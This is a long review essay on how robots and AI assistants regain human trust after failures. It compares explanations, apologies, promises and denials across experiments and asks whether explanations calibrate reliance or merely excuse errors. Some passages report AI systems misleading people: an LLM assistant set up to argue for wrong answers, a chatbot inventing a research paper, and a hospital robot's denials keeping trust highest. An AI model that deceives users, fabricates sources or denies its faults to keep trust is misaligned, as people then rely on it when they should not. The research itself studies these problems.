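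The explanations could not have helped participants decide when to rely on the robot either, because it was equally reliable on simple and complex deliveries and the researchers set its failures at random. One long explanation was that a smudged camera had caused the problem and that a staff member had cleaned it, so it would not happen again, but the failure rate stayed the same.

The study is small, with 16 people in the analysis. Every failure came with a message, so the study cannot show how much people would have trusted the robot without one. Steering by hand also takes effort, which the score did not count. The robot had a new name in each round, so some participants may have blamed each failure on a different robot. But the researchers told people to maximise their score, and by that standard the high trust was a mistake.

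### Weighing an explanation or just noticing it

Attribution theory assumes that the listener takes in the cause given in the explanation. In the two-route account, however, the listener may either weigh the explanation (the central route) or merely notice that the robot had a reason and treat that as a good sign (the peripheral route).

Which of these happens depends partly on the listener and their workload. Pak and Rovira expect people to weigh explanations more thoroughly if they have more working memory and attention to spare, or if they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They expect people under a high workload to process even an informative message only lightly. This is awkward for the informing view, because people mostly hand work to robots when they have too much to do, so the worker who would gain most from knowing which boxes to check may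 be least able to think about what the robot said.

Pak and Rovira apply the account to several earlier experiments. In a video study by Lyons, Hamdan and Vo, a detailed explanation of a robot's unexpected behaviour restored trust, but merely acknowledging the behaviour did not, even with the added claim that it served the mission. On this account, viewers could take in the details because watching a video is undemanding. In Xu and Howard's driving task, an emotional apology tended to do better than an explanation, though the differences were not statistically significant. Pak and Rovira suggest that participants were too busy driving to process the explanation.

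These interpretations came after the results, and Pak and Rovira's judgments of how informative a message is are questionable. They count the explanation in Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment as highly informative and attribute its success to the central route, but it only restated the error. If it did restore trust, participants probably responded to the fact that the robot had offered an explanation, which would be the peripheral route. Pak and Rovira also rate an explanation in Kohn and colleagues' study of self-driving cars as highly informative, yet suggest that it may have had no effect because it lacked detail.

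A fair test would need to measure how informative an explanation is in a way that does not depend on the test's result. One possible measure is whether people who heard the explanation can predict the system's next failure better than people who did not.

On Pak and Rovira's account, an empty excuse should do little lasting damage, because it works by the peripheral route, whose effects should fade. Long explanations that describe a cause in detail without saying when it will cause a failure are a further worry. In the hospital experiment, one long explanation blamed a new power-saving mode that misjudged how much power the robot needed. A listener could think hard about this, find it convincing and still have no idea which delivery would fail next. On the same account, trust that returns in this way should last, because the listener has weighed the details.

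### Explanations with no information in them

Researchers can isolate the effect of merely having a reason by giving people an empty one, which psychologists call a placebic reason. In the best-known study, published in 1978, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had an experimenter ask people at a university photocopier to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93 per cent agreed, about as many as when the reason was being in a rush (94 per cent).

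The effect disappeared when the request was larger. With 20 pages to copy, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42 per cent agreed when they heard about the rush. People seem to stop accepting an empty reason when the favour is a bigger inconvenience, which fits Pak and Rovira's claim that motivation affects how carefully a listener weighs a message. The result also suggests that an empty explanation will work best after minor failures.

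Folkes partly repeated the study in 1985 and found that people were less willing to agree when the reason was something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait. So even in a small matter, people took in some of the reason's content, and what influenced them was controllability, a factor in attribution theory.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people, split into three groups, used a prototype that made nutrition recommendations with no explanations, real explanations or placebic ones. Placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to those from real ones. With only about ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the explanations accompanied recommendations, not failures. Still, it shows how an explanation might earn trust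 without giving any real information.

Real information can also make people less watchful. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,250 online workers estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Showing people more of the data behind the model's predictions made them worse at noticing unusual apartments and correcting the model's mistakes about them. The cause might be information overload rather than reassurance.

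*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, cites earlier findings that plausible advice can lead people to trust wrong information, especially when they know little about the topic. People with little knowledge also most need help deciding when to doubt the system.

### Excuse or diagnosis

Wang, Pynadath and Hill reply most directly to the 2003 study in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. They argue that the explanation Dzindolet and colleagues gave served more or less as an "excuse" for the aid's unreliability, because participants received it before they began using the aid and it was not designed to help them diagnose when to trust a recommendation. Wang and colleagues' own robots explained each recommendation as they made it, so that users could judge whether to trust it.

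The point about timing is weaker than it looks. Mozannar and colleagues taught people about the AI's weak spots before the test, and they still spotted traffic lights more accurately afterwards. A user can apply advance notice to a particular case if the notice describes which cases to watch for. Timing matters more to how far the 2003 result applies to trust repair. A participant who already had a reason for the aid's errors could use it as soon as an error appeared. Someone who hears the reason only afterwards may already have lost trust, and the same explanation might have less effect.

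The point about diagnosis is better. Confusing shadows are a kind of failure condition, because participants could see whether a slide had trees in it. But the condition covers only false alarms, in which the detector reports a soldier who is not there, and not the soldiers it misses. If most of the slides showed trees, the condition also applied to most of them. By the measures Stringham and colleagues proposed, it would then cover many of the false alarms, but its error ratio would be barely worse than the aid's average.

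Some participants may still have used it, for instance by looking again whenever the aid reported a soldier beside a tree. Comparing reliance on the two aids cannot rule this out, because it measures calibration but not resolution. To measure resolution, the researchers would have needed to compare how often people followed the aid when it was right with how often they followed it when it was wrong.

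That comparison separates excuses from diagnostic explanations in general. After an excuse, people follow the system more often whether it is right or wrong. After a diagnostic explanation, they follow it less often when it is wrong, and about as often or more often when it is right. Average trust may rise in both cases. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, found that recovering trust was the most popular reason for studying them and the most common outcome to measure. Researchers with that aim can easily count an excuse as a success.

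An explanation can also both excuse a failure and help people judge when to trust the robot. A worker who hears that the robot misreads glossy labels may forgive it for getting the wrong box and start checking for gloss. Whether the explanation leads to better checking depends on the worker's situation as well as the wording. If the worker's aisle is too dark to see gloss, the explanation only excuses the error.

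Wang and colleagues' reply therefore shows that explanations can be diagnostic, but not how many are. In their experiment, people made better decisions when a faulty robot reported its confidence or sensor readings, but they also trusted it almost as much as a flawless one. The researchers had built a model of the robot's sensors and beliefs, which supplied the information for these explanations. Most trust repair studies use messages more like "I had a power problem and had to recharge sooner than planned", a short explanation from the hospital experiment that gives a cause but doesn't help people recognize the next failure.

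The excuse view is well supported for explanations without diagnostic content. It goes too far if it is extended to all explanations, because the descriptions that Cabrera and colleagues tested stopped people from following the AI's mistakes about woodpeckers.

### How later papers cite the 2003 study

Later researchers cite the 2003 study for different conclusions, and Wang and colleagues do so within a single paper. They first cite it as evidence that explanations written by hand can make a robot's decisions transparent and improve trust, but in their discussion they describe the study's explanation as an excuse. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that reliance rose when participants received reasons for the aid's errors, but leaves out that the trust was sometimes unwarranted. Someone who read only that review would probably see the result as favorable to explanations.

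*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that feedback about a system's limitations and errors improves calibration and helps users avoid both overreliance and disuse. The study supports the claim about disuse, since people who knew why the aid erred stopped avoiding the good one, but it found the opposite for overreliance.

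Their own experiment does not depend on the mistake. In their simulation of course advising, with 157 participants, an adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser, and having an AI visibly catch those errors did not significantly lessen the loss. They cite the camouflaged-soldier experiments mainly to support the expectation that people's trust responds to errors and to how a system communicates about them, which the experiments do show. But someone who relied on their summary would think the experiments had settled the matter in favour of explanations. In fact, the explanation increased reliance on the inferior aid, when better calibration would have reduced it.

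## The view that performance matters more than words

On the performance view, users judge a system mainly by what they see it do, so designers should spend their effort on making it fail less often. A robot that keeps bringing the wrong box soon loses whatever goodwill its explanation earned, and one that brings the right one the next fifty times hardly needs an explanation. Anyone who has worked with an unreliable machine may therefore doubt the assumption, shared by the informing view and the excuse view, that what a system tells people after a failure makes a real difference to how they treat it.

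### Why a record should outweigh a remark

A designer can program any robot to apologize, whether it works well or badly, so an apology is weak evidence of the robot's reliability. A run of successes at the task is better evidence because it is much harder to fake.

Suppose a worker thinks a warehouse robot is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 95 per cent of the time, or a bad one, which is right 60 per cent of the time. Each box the robot handles correctly multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. After ten correct boxes in a row, the odds are about 99 to 1. A mistake divides the odds by 0.40/0.05, or 8, which cancels out more than four correct boxes. If both kinds of robot apologise after every mistake, the apology doesn't change the odds.

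This argument is strong against apologies, promises and vague explanations. It is weaker against a specific explanation such as "I misread glossy labels", which is just as easy to program but implies a prediction that the worker can check on the next few boxes. Whether the worker should believe the explanation still depends on how the robot handles those boxes.

Research on trust in robots generally fits the performance view. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of 69 studies with 7,769 participants. The robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. People's general readiness to trust and their expertise were weaker predictors, each with a correlation of 0.22. But these findings concern what makes people trust robots in the first place, and trust might recover differently after a failure.

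### How much verbal repair achieves

Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis of trust recovery combined 22 studies of human-robot interaction, with 3,763 participants in total, that all compared repair messages with no repair (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Trust can recover without any message if the robot's next attempts succeed, so without that comparison researchers might credit the apology with the whole recovery.

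Repair messages had a statistically significant but small effect. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the messages generally had limited success in restoring perceived trustworthiness. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and concluded that the field needed to change direction.

A small average effect might mean that messages rarely work, or that they help in some circumstances and do nothing or harm in others. Some evidence supports the second reading. In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert counted three earlier studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they did not and one in which they reduced it. In later work, they found that apologies did more for people who thought robots could have emotions, and explanations did more for people who thought robots acted on intentions.

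Their 2022 experiment lets readers compare the effect of a failure with the effect of a message. Five groups of 20 people played the warehouse game, with the wrong boxes at positions three, six and nine. After each error, four of the groups each heard a different message (an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise), and the fifth heard nothing. Participants rated their trust just before each error and again after the error and any message.

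People with the silent, faulty robot lost more trust than those whose robot made no errors, by 1.76 standard deviations after the first error, 1.51 after the second and 1.40 after the third. These are very large differences for a psychology experiment. By contrast, the choice of message had no significant overall effect after any of the errors. After allowing for other factors, it explained an estimated 9 per cent of the variation in trust loss after the first error, 5 per cent after the second and 2 per cent after the third.

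With 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the result after the first error was close to significance (p = 0.063). After the second error, promises did more for people who liked the idea of working with robots. The explanation again only restated the error, so the experiment is a poor test of what a good explanation could do.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) suggests that apologies only partly repair trust. A robot's expressive apologies restored much of people's good opinion of how it communicated, but only part of their confidence in its competence and less still in its decisions. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct its mistake than about its expressions. The study recommends that robots combine apologies with corrective action and, on information tasks, with evidence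 the user can check, such as a photo of the workspace.

### When the robot fails again

When a robot fails again, people can judge whether its earlier message deserved belief. In Esterwood and Robert's "Three strikes and you are out!" experiment, 240 participants worked with a robot that made mistakes and followed them with a message meant to repair trust. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), none of the four kinds of message fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes.

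The damage is clearest for perceived ability and integrity, two of the three components of trustworthiness. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises gradually stop restoring them as failures accumulate. Trust also falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler replies. This makes sense, since a third wrong box is further evidence about the robot's ability, and a third promise to do better makes the first two look insincere. Words may do more for benevolence, the third component. In Esterwood and Robert's original warehouse experiment, a promise improved ratings of the robot's benevolence but not of its ability or integrity.

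*When Robots Say No* points out that the robot in the "Three strikes" experiment kept failing, so there may not have been time to repair trust before the next mistake. Full repair is also a problematic standard. In the 2022 experiment, participants first rated their trust after two correct boxes, when the robot had a perfect record. Someone who returned to that level after three wrong boxes out of nine would have been ignoring the evidence. Messages lose their effect when repeated, which is mostly good for calibration, though it may disappoint a designer who wants trust restored.

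Esterwood advised that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back trust. But he also worried that people would not give a robot the chance to show that it had improved, and Robert expected some people to work around the robot. This is a difficulty for the performance view, because someone who has stopped using the robot sees none of its later successes and has to hear about the improvement from the robot or somebody else.

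### What a small effect on trust can show

The meta-analysis measured how much messages restored trust compared with silence, not how well people's trust matched the robot's reliability. An explanation may improve that match without changing overall trust ratings, as Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions of an AI's weak spots did, and it would then count as a failure in a trust repair study.

To test Esterwood's hypothesis that explanations work by informing the listener, researchers would need to give explanations that contain new information and measure what listeners learned from them. A small effect from scripts that only restate the error is weak evidence against the effectiveness of explanations that name a failure condition.

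The result fits the excuse view less well. If a typical explanation were a powerful excuse, people who heard one should trust the robot much more than people who heard nothing. The strongest findings for the excuse view may depend on particular conditions, such as the advance notice that participants received in the camouflaged-soldier experiments.

### What people are told and what they see

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) measured trust calibration and compared the effect of what people were told about an AI with the effect of the cases they saw. (XAI means explainable AI.) The 418 participants, a representative sample of the British public, judged a system that classifies skin lesions as harmless or cancerous. For each of 15 cases, they saw the image, a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction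 was, and a map of the areas that had most influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy earned a bonus.

Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. This gave the fifth group a fairly concrete explanation of how the AI could fail. Each participant also received one of five sets of cases at random, and the AI did better on some sets than on others.

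Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the AI's performance, using six benchmarks such as its accuracy. The set of cases participants saw explained on average 31 per cent of the variation in this distance for trust ratings and 33 per cent for accuracy estimates. The introduction they were given explained about a further 3 per cent in each. For a general trust questionnaire at the end, the cases explained 12 per cent and the introduction 1.5 per cent. They concluded that the cases people experienced mattered more than what they had been told.

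The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the benchmarks came from the cases themselves, so the set a participant saw could change the distance between their trust rating and the benchmark without changing their trust. If everyone rated their trust at 70, participants whose AI was right 70 per cent of the time would count as perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI was right half the time would be off by 20 points. The set of cases would explain all of the variation in calibration, although nobody had learned anything. The two influences were about equal for the trust ratings themselves, which do not depend on the benchmarks. The set of cases explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in trust, and the introduction explained a further 5.4 per cent.

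Calibration did not noticeably improve over the 15 cases either. Trust ratings fell slightly, but the researchers could not fit a stable statistical model of calibration over time, so the results do not show that people failed to learn. Learning would have been hard anyway, because nobody told participants which predictions were right, and members of the public usually cannot check a melanoma diagnosis by looking at the picture.

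Only the warning about distorted images affected case-by-case calibration, compared with no examples. After allowing for differences between participants, the effect was significant on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for accuracy estimates. Ventura and colleagues call the effect reliable in their abstract and inconsistent in their discussion, and "inconsistent" seems fairer. Still, the one kind of information that helped described a failure condition, which gives the informing view some support.

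The support is limited because the warning also raised trust. People who received it rated the predictions about 73 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. That could be a reasonable response to candour or to the extra information, but an excuse might have the same effect. Telling these apart would require testing whether people trusted the AI less on blurred images in particular. The researchers did not choose the 15 cases for blur or rotation, so participants had little opportunity to use the warning.

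### Learning from an assistant that is always wrong

The performance view relies on users finding out how the system performed. A worker who compares serial numbers finds out at once, but someone who asks an AI about a medical symptom may never find out. Rare failures are also hard to learn from. If a system fails once in a hundred uses, a user has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure in the first fifty.

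*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from an assistant's record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on a large language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

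The 123 psychology students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not, and made the task harder for the assistant. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer on it.

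| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after an assistant that was always right | Switched after an assistant that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, whether the assistant had always been right or always been wrong made no significant difference to whether people took its advice. With feedback, people learned, but 61 per cent of those in the first experiment still took the assistant's advice on a question they were unsure about after it had given four wrong answers out of four. In the third experiment, the figure was 21 per cent, which was not significantly above the roughly 3 per cent that Jones and colleagues would have expected by chance. So feedback can nearly eliminate overreliance when people are confident in their own knowledge, but it does much less when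 they are unsure, which is when they are most likely to ask for help.

Trust also started high and fell, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain confidence. A fourth experiment with feedback, using a newer model and a broader group of adults, found the same pattern. When the assistant was right half the time, the share of participants who switched to its answer fell from 74 per cent in the first conversation to 55 per cent in the last. People who start with high trust need to see failures to calibrate it, and they have few opportunities to do so when a system rarely fails or nobody notices its failures.

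These experiments are also evidence against the claim that words matter little. In one version of the third experiment, the assistant stated its answer without any conversation. This persuaded 17 per cent of people on the last question, compared with 42 per cent for conversations. After four wrong answers with feedback on each, a conversation still persuaded 21 per cent and a bare answer 6 per cent. The assistant was arguing for its answer rather than explaining a failure, so these results don't show that a repair message would be as persuasive.

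People had some ability to recognise a bad argument without feedback. Across the four experiments, in conversations where the assistant's record could not reveal the answer, the assistant persuaded 81 per cent of people when it was arguing for the truth and 71 per cent when it was not. In the statistical model, the difference was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90 per cent confident in their own answer beforehand, and about one point for people who were 50 per cent confident.

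Feedback taught people how often the assistant was wrong, but not why. In the first experiment, participants rated how often it had been incorrect on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave the good assistant 3.0, the mixed one 4.6 and the bad one 5.6. They thought it almost equally likely that the bad assistant had made honest errors (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The reason matters because an assistant that is merely ignorant of physics may still be worth asking about something else, while one that is following instructions to mislead is not.

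## Whether explanations restore more trust than apologies, promises and denials

People can learn from feedback how often a system fails, but they need something else, such as an explanation, to learn why. Most experiments comparing explanations with apologies, promises and denials, however, measure only how much trust returns. Explanations do best in some of these experiments and poorly in others, and much of this variation comes from what the researchers had the system say.

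### Explaining compared with apologising

In their 2021 warehouse experiment, Esterwood and Robert tested all four replies on the same mistake. Each of the 164 participants worked with one of two simulated robots, a mechanical arm or a human-like machine resembling the commercial robot Pepper, and heard the same reply after each of its three errors.

The robot's reply did not significantly affect how able people thought it was. Explanations earned the highest ratings for integrity, significantly above denials. Promises earned the highest ratings for benevolence, significantly above both explanations and denials. A robot that admitted the serial number was wrong probably seemed more honest than one that insisted it was right. If the explanation had taught people about the robot's weaknesses, it would be expected to change their ratings of its ability.

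Even that result is tentative. Explanations ranked highest on integrity only when the human-like robot gave them, and promises ranked highest when the robot arm replied. Each combination of robot and reply had about 20 participants, and Esterwood and Robert call the results preliminary. Every robot gave some reply, so the ranking cannot show whether the best reply worked better than no reply.

*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) separated the effects of explaining and apologising more cleanly. Its 66 participants, most of them students, played a game in which a virtual robot advised them as they hurried back to a base camp. The robot failed to detect an approaching enemy, and then expressed regret, explained the failure, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the robot expressed regret, and it recovered more when the robot also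 explained the failure.

With 14 to 18 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from explaining alone. The game may also have favoured expressions of regret, because the fastest player won 50 euros, and Pak and Rovira would expect people in a hurry to respond more to a message's tone than to its content.

In a later experiment, reported in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed people videos of a house search in which a small drone reported whether each floor was safe. The drone called the second floor clear, and the searcher then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. The drone blamed a faulty camera and apologised for the danger in half the participants' videos, and stayed silent in the rest.

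Among 64 civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points on a six-point scale after the message and by 0.34 after silence. Among 65 military participants, the message made no significant difference. Some of them said afterwards that soldiers admit to being wrong but seldom say sorry, so the expression of regret that had helped with students may have sounded out of place to them.

When the drone stayed silent, the civilians' trust partly recovered even before they learned whether its next advice was right. Kox and colleagues suggest that a period without new danger was enough to reassure them.

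### Keeping trust and winning it back

In the hospital delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, denial was best at keeping trust high after a failure, but the only messages that ever won back trust that was already low were the long explanation (with a probability of 0.10) and the apology and promise (0.04). A successful delivery with no message did so with a probability of 0.21.

Combining the model's estimates shows which ranking matters more. Suppose a worker sends the robot on every round and the robot denies its failures. The robot fails a quarter of the time and the worker loses trust after 12 per cent of failures, so the chance of dropping from high trust to low in each round is 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03. The chance of returning to high trust is 0.75 × 0.21 = 0.1575, because the worker regains trust after 21 per cent of successes and never after a failure. In the long run, the worker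 has high trust 0.1575 / (0.1575 + 0.03) = 84 per cent of the time.

The same calculation gives 79 per cent for the short explanation, 74 per cent for the long one and 67 per cent for the apology and promise. The long explanation is better at winning trust back, but not by enough to make up for the trust it fails to keep. These figures come from 16 people, and the probability of 0.10 probably reflects only a handful of recoveries. But they suggest that a designer who wanted as much trust as possible would choose the denial.

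Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but accept it when the robot is telling the truth. Their experiment could not distinguish between the two cases, because the failures occurred at random and were unrelated to the smudged cameras, mixed-up room numbers and absent patients described in the robot's messages.

### Explaining a mistake and explaining a choice

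A robot can also cause harm by doing what its designers intended, for example by taking a risk to save time. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues compared explanations of errors with explanations of such choices in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025). Each of 44 students went on two simulated reconnaissance missions behind a guide, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, who was meant to steer them around explosives. Midway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead.

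On one mission, the guide then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because time was short. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it and again after the explanation. Ratings were similar for human and robot guides.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
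|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Explaining the error raised all three ratings. Explaining the choice raised only ability, while integrity barely moved and benevolence fell further.

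Kox and colleagues expected ratings of the guide's ability to stay low after it admitted to a weak sensor, and they offer two reasons why the ratings recovered. First, the guide accepted responsibility, which made the explanation partly an apology. Second, some students seem to have blamed the sensor and not the guide. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". If this was the main reason, the recovery was a mistake, because the robot will have the same weak sensor on its next mission.

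The study had no guide that stayed silent, so some of the recovery in perceived ability may have come from walking on without another explosion, as it did for the civilians' trust in the drone. Perceived benevolence rose by 0.7 after one explanation and fell by 0.5 after the other. The passage of time cannot explain that gap, because the two missions ran to the same timetable.

The choice explanation is more useful because a scout learns from it that the guide will accept more danger when the mission is running late, and can watch for that. Knowing that the sensor is weak doesn't help a scout predict which explosives the guide will miss. Yet the choice explanation restored less trust. Kox and colleagues point out that a fall in trust can be a sensible response to learning a partner's priorities. They suggest that both explanations may have helped students calibrate their trust, but they did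 not test this.

However, students presumably marked the guide down for what it had done, not for giving an informative explanation. A useful explanation that gave a kinder reason might do well on both counts. The firefighting game in *When Robots Say No* offers some support for this. Halfway through, a robot teammate refused to help the player with a fire. Half of the 38 players saw the message "I'm busy", and the other half were told that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. In both cases the robot came back after 30 seconds.

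At first, players lost about as much trust whether or not they were given the reason. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell from about 8 to 4.3 among players who saw "I'm busy" and to 4.7 among those given the reason. By the end of the game, it had risen to 7.9 among players who knew the reason but only to 6.2 among the others. The researchers think people may first react emotionally to a refusal and weigh the reasons later.

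A longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives less support. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and by 5.8 with it. Only the first drop was statistically significant, which the researchers treat as a sign that the reason helped, but the two drops are almost the same size. The researchers also did not compare the reason with an apology, promise or denial.

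How people interpret the failure seems to affect how well the other replies work too. In *I Don't Believe You*, a robot broke a promise to each of 82 participants in a competitive game, presented the breach as either incompetence or dishonesty, and then apologised or denied it. *When Robots Say No* summarises the finding that an apology can repair trust when people attribute the failure to incompetence. Esterwood and Robert cite experiments in which apologies worked better after failures of ability and denials after failures of integrity, but Kox and colleagues cite another that found the reverse. The task may also matter. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, an expressive apology repaired trust better after a failed delivery than after a wrong answer.

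### What the explanations contained

In these experiments, "explanation" refers to very different messages. The table gives each message's key wording, anything else that came with it, and what the listener could look out for next time.

| Experiment | Central words of the explanation | What came with it | What to look out for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (Esterwood and Robert) | "that was the wrong serial number" | Nothing | Nothing |
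| House search (Kox and colleagues) | "faulty signal from infrared camera" | An apology | Nothing |
| Mission, error (Kox and colleagues) | "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive" | An admission of fault | Nothing in particular |
| Mission, choice (Kox and colleagues) | "we had to keep moving" | An admission of danger | Time pressure |
| Delivery, short (Mangalindan and colleagues) | "I mixed up the room numbers" | Nothing | Nothing |
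| Delivery, long (Mangalindan and colleagues) | "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again" | A promise | Nothing |
| Refusal (*When Robots Say No*) | "I need to go help someone evacuate" | Nothing | People who need rescuing |

Only two of these messages name a circumstance that a listener could watch for, and both describe a robot's priorities rather than a malfunction. The warehouse robot named its error but no circumstance. The drone and the military guide named a faulty part, but a person walking behind them cannot see when a sensor is about to miss something.

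The message categories also overlap. Both versions of the delivery robot's long explanation end with a promise, one of them by reporting that engineers are fixing the power-saving mode that caused the trouble. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that the long explanation won trust back because it described a remedy. The study therefore compared a promise plus a cause with a promise plus an apology. One of the denials also included an explanation, since it blamed the room information that somebody had given the robot. Researchers who rank such messages cannot tell whether the cause, the remedy or the shift of blame restored trust.

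A better explanation could not have taught people much in these tasks either, because there was almost nothing to learn. The delivery robot failed at random. The drone and the military guide each failed once per run, and the firefighting robot refused once. The warehouse robot brought the wrong box every third time, so participants could have predicted the next error by counting, but none of the replies mentioned this pattern. Participants could also catch every wrong box by comparing the serial numbers, so their approvals and rejections would not show whether they had noticed the pattern.

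Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, plan to use the same warehouse simulator to test whether a joke helps a robot's apology after small and large errors. They will ask participants about their trust, its recovery, the interaction and whether they would use the robot again. As in earlier work, they list no measure of whether participants can tell when the robot will next go wrong.

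### When the system speaks

Most of these robots responded straight after the failure. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) found that this may be the wrong moment. Participants followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room, and the robot either went directly or wandered through another room first. Then a fire alarm went off, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow either the robot to an unmarked exit or a sign to a marked exit about as far away.

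After the direct route, 71 per cent of participants followed the robot, compared with 24 per cent after the detour. An apology or a promise at the meeting room did not significantly change the rate after the detour. When the robot gave the same apology or promise during the emergency, participants followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble at that point did not help, so the apology and promise did not work just by attracting attention.

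Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "this time" is concrete, whereas "next time" may never come. The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the early and late promises differed significantly in their effect and the early and late apologies did not. The analysis left out the 29 per cent of participants who could not identify what the robot had told them, so the results apply to people who noticed the message, which many people in a real fire might not.

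The experiment tested a reason for following the robot now, "This exit is closer". It did not test a failure explanation, because the robot never explained its detour. The reason worked as well as the late apology and promise. It was not really true, since the two exits were about equally far away, but participants accepted it without checking. People can check a claim about distance fairly easily in principle, but participants had only 30 seconds.

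A diagnostic explanation, such as one about glossy labels, adds most when the worker can see the condition and the robot cannot. The worker then needs to hear it beforehand, because the robot can't tell when a reminder would be useful. A robot that can recognise glossy boxes could wait and give the reminder when the next one comes up, but it could also simply flag the box.

A system can also state how certain it is before it fails. In the house-search experiment, the drone gave a percentage certainty with each piece of advice in half of its runs. It stated 80 per cent for its first warning, which was correct, and 70 per cent for the all-clear that turned out to be wrong. After the error, civilians trusted the drone 0.43 points more if it had given percentages. Military participants also trusted the drone slightly more overall when it gave percentages, but these did not significantly reduce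 their loss of trust.

Unlike the apology, the percentages gave people information about each floor before they entered it, and the lower figure accompanied the bad advice. But participants watched a recording and made no decisions, so the experiment could not show whether they would have used this information, for example by climbing the stairs more carefully at 70 per cent than at 80.

### The price of a promise

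A promise is the only one of these replies that later events can plainly contradict. In an online experiment, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (*Robot Broken Promise?*, 2023) studied a robot that repeatedly gave mismatched verbal and non-verbal information. Making a promise and then breaking it reduced trust significantly more than a general apology did.

Any explanation that comes with a promise should have the same drawback. After a robot blames a smudged lens and says that the lens is now clean, another wrong delivery will reduce trust in both its ability and its word. Participants in the hospital experiment never saw the same robot fail again after such an explanation, because each round had a robot with a new name. Someone who sent a robot on all 60 rounds would have seen about 15 failures, and could have heard one robot after another promise that the problem would not recur. In a hospital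 with a single robot, the long explanation would probably lose its effect much sooner.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents built on large language models. It treats an agent's apology as cheap talk, a statement that does not bind the agent, and examines whether the agent's later choices match the apology. Most studies of how people respond to apologies do not examine this, because the researchers fix the system's later behaviour in advance.

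### Apologies from chatbots

Chatbots often apologise, and they can tailor the apology to the mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which kind of apology they preferred. Participants read three conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot in a mistake. In one, it gives her the wrong time for a booking. In another, it invents a research paper. In the third, it suggests nursing or teaching when she asks for career advice, and she asks whether it would have told a boy the same.

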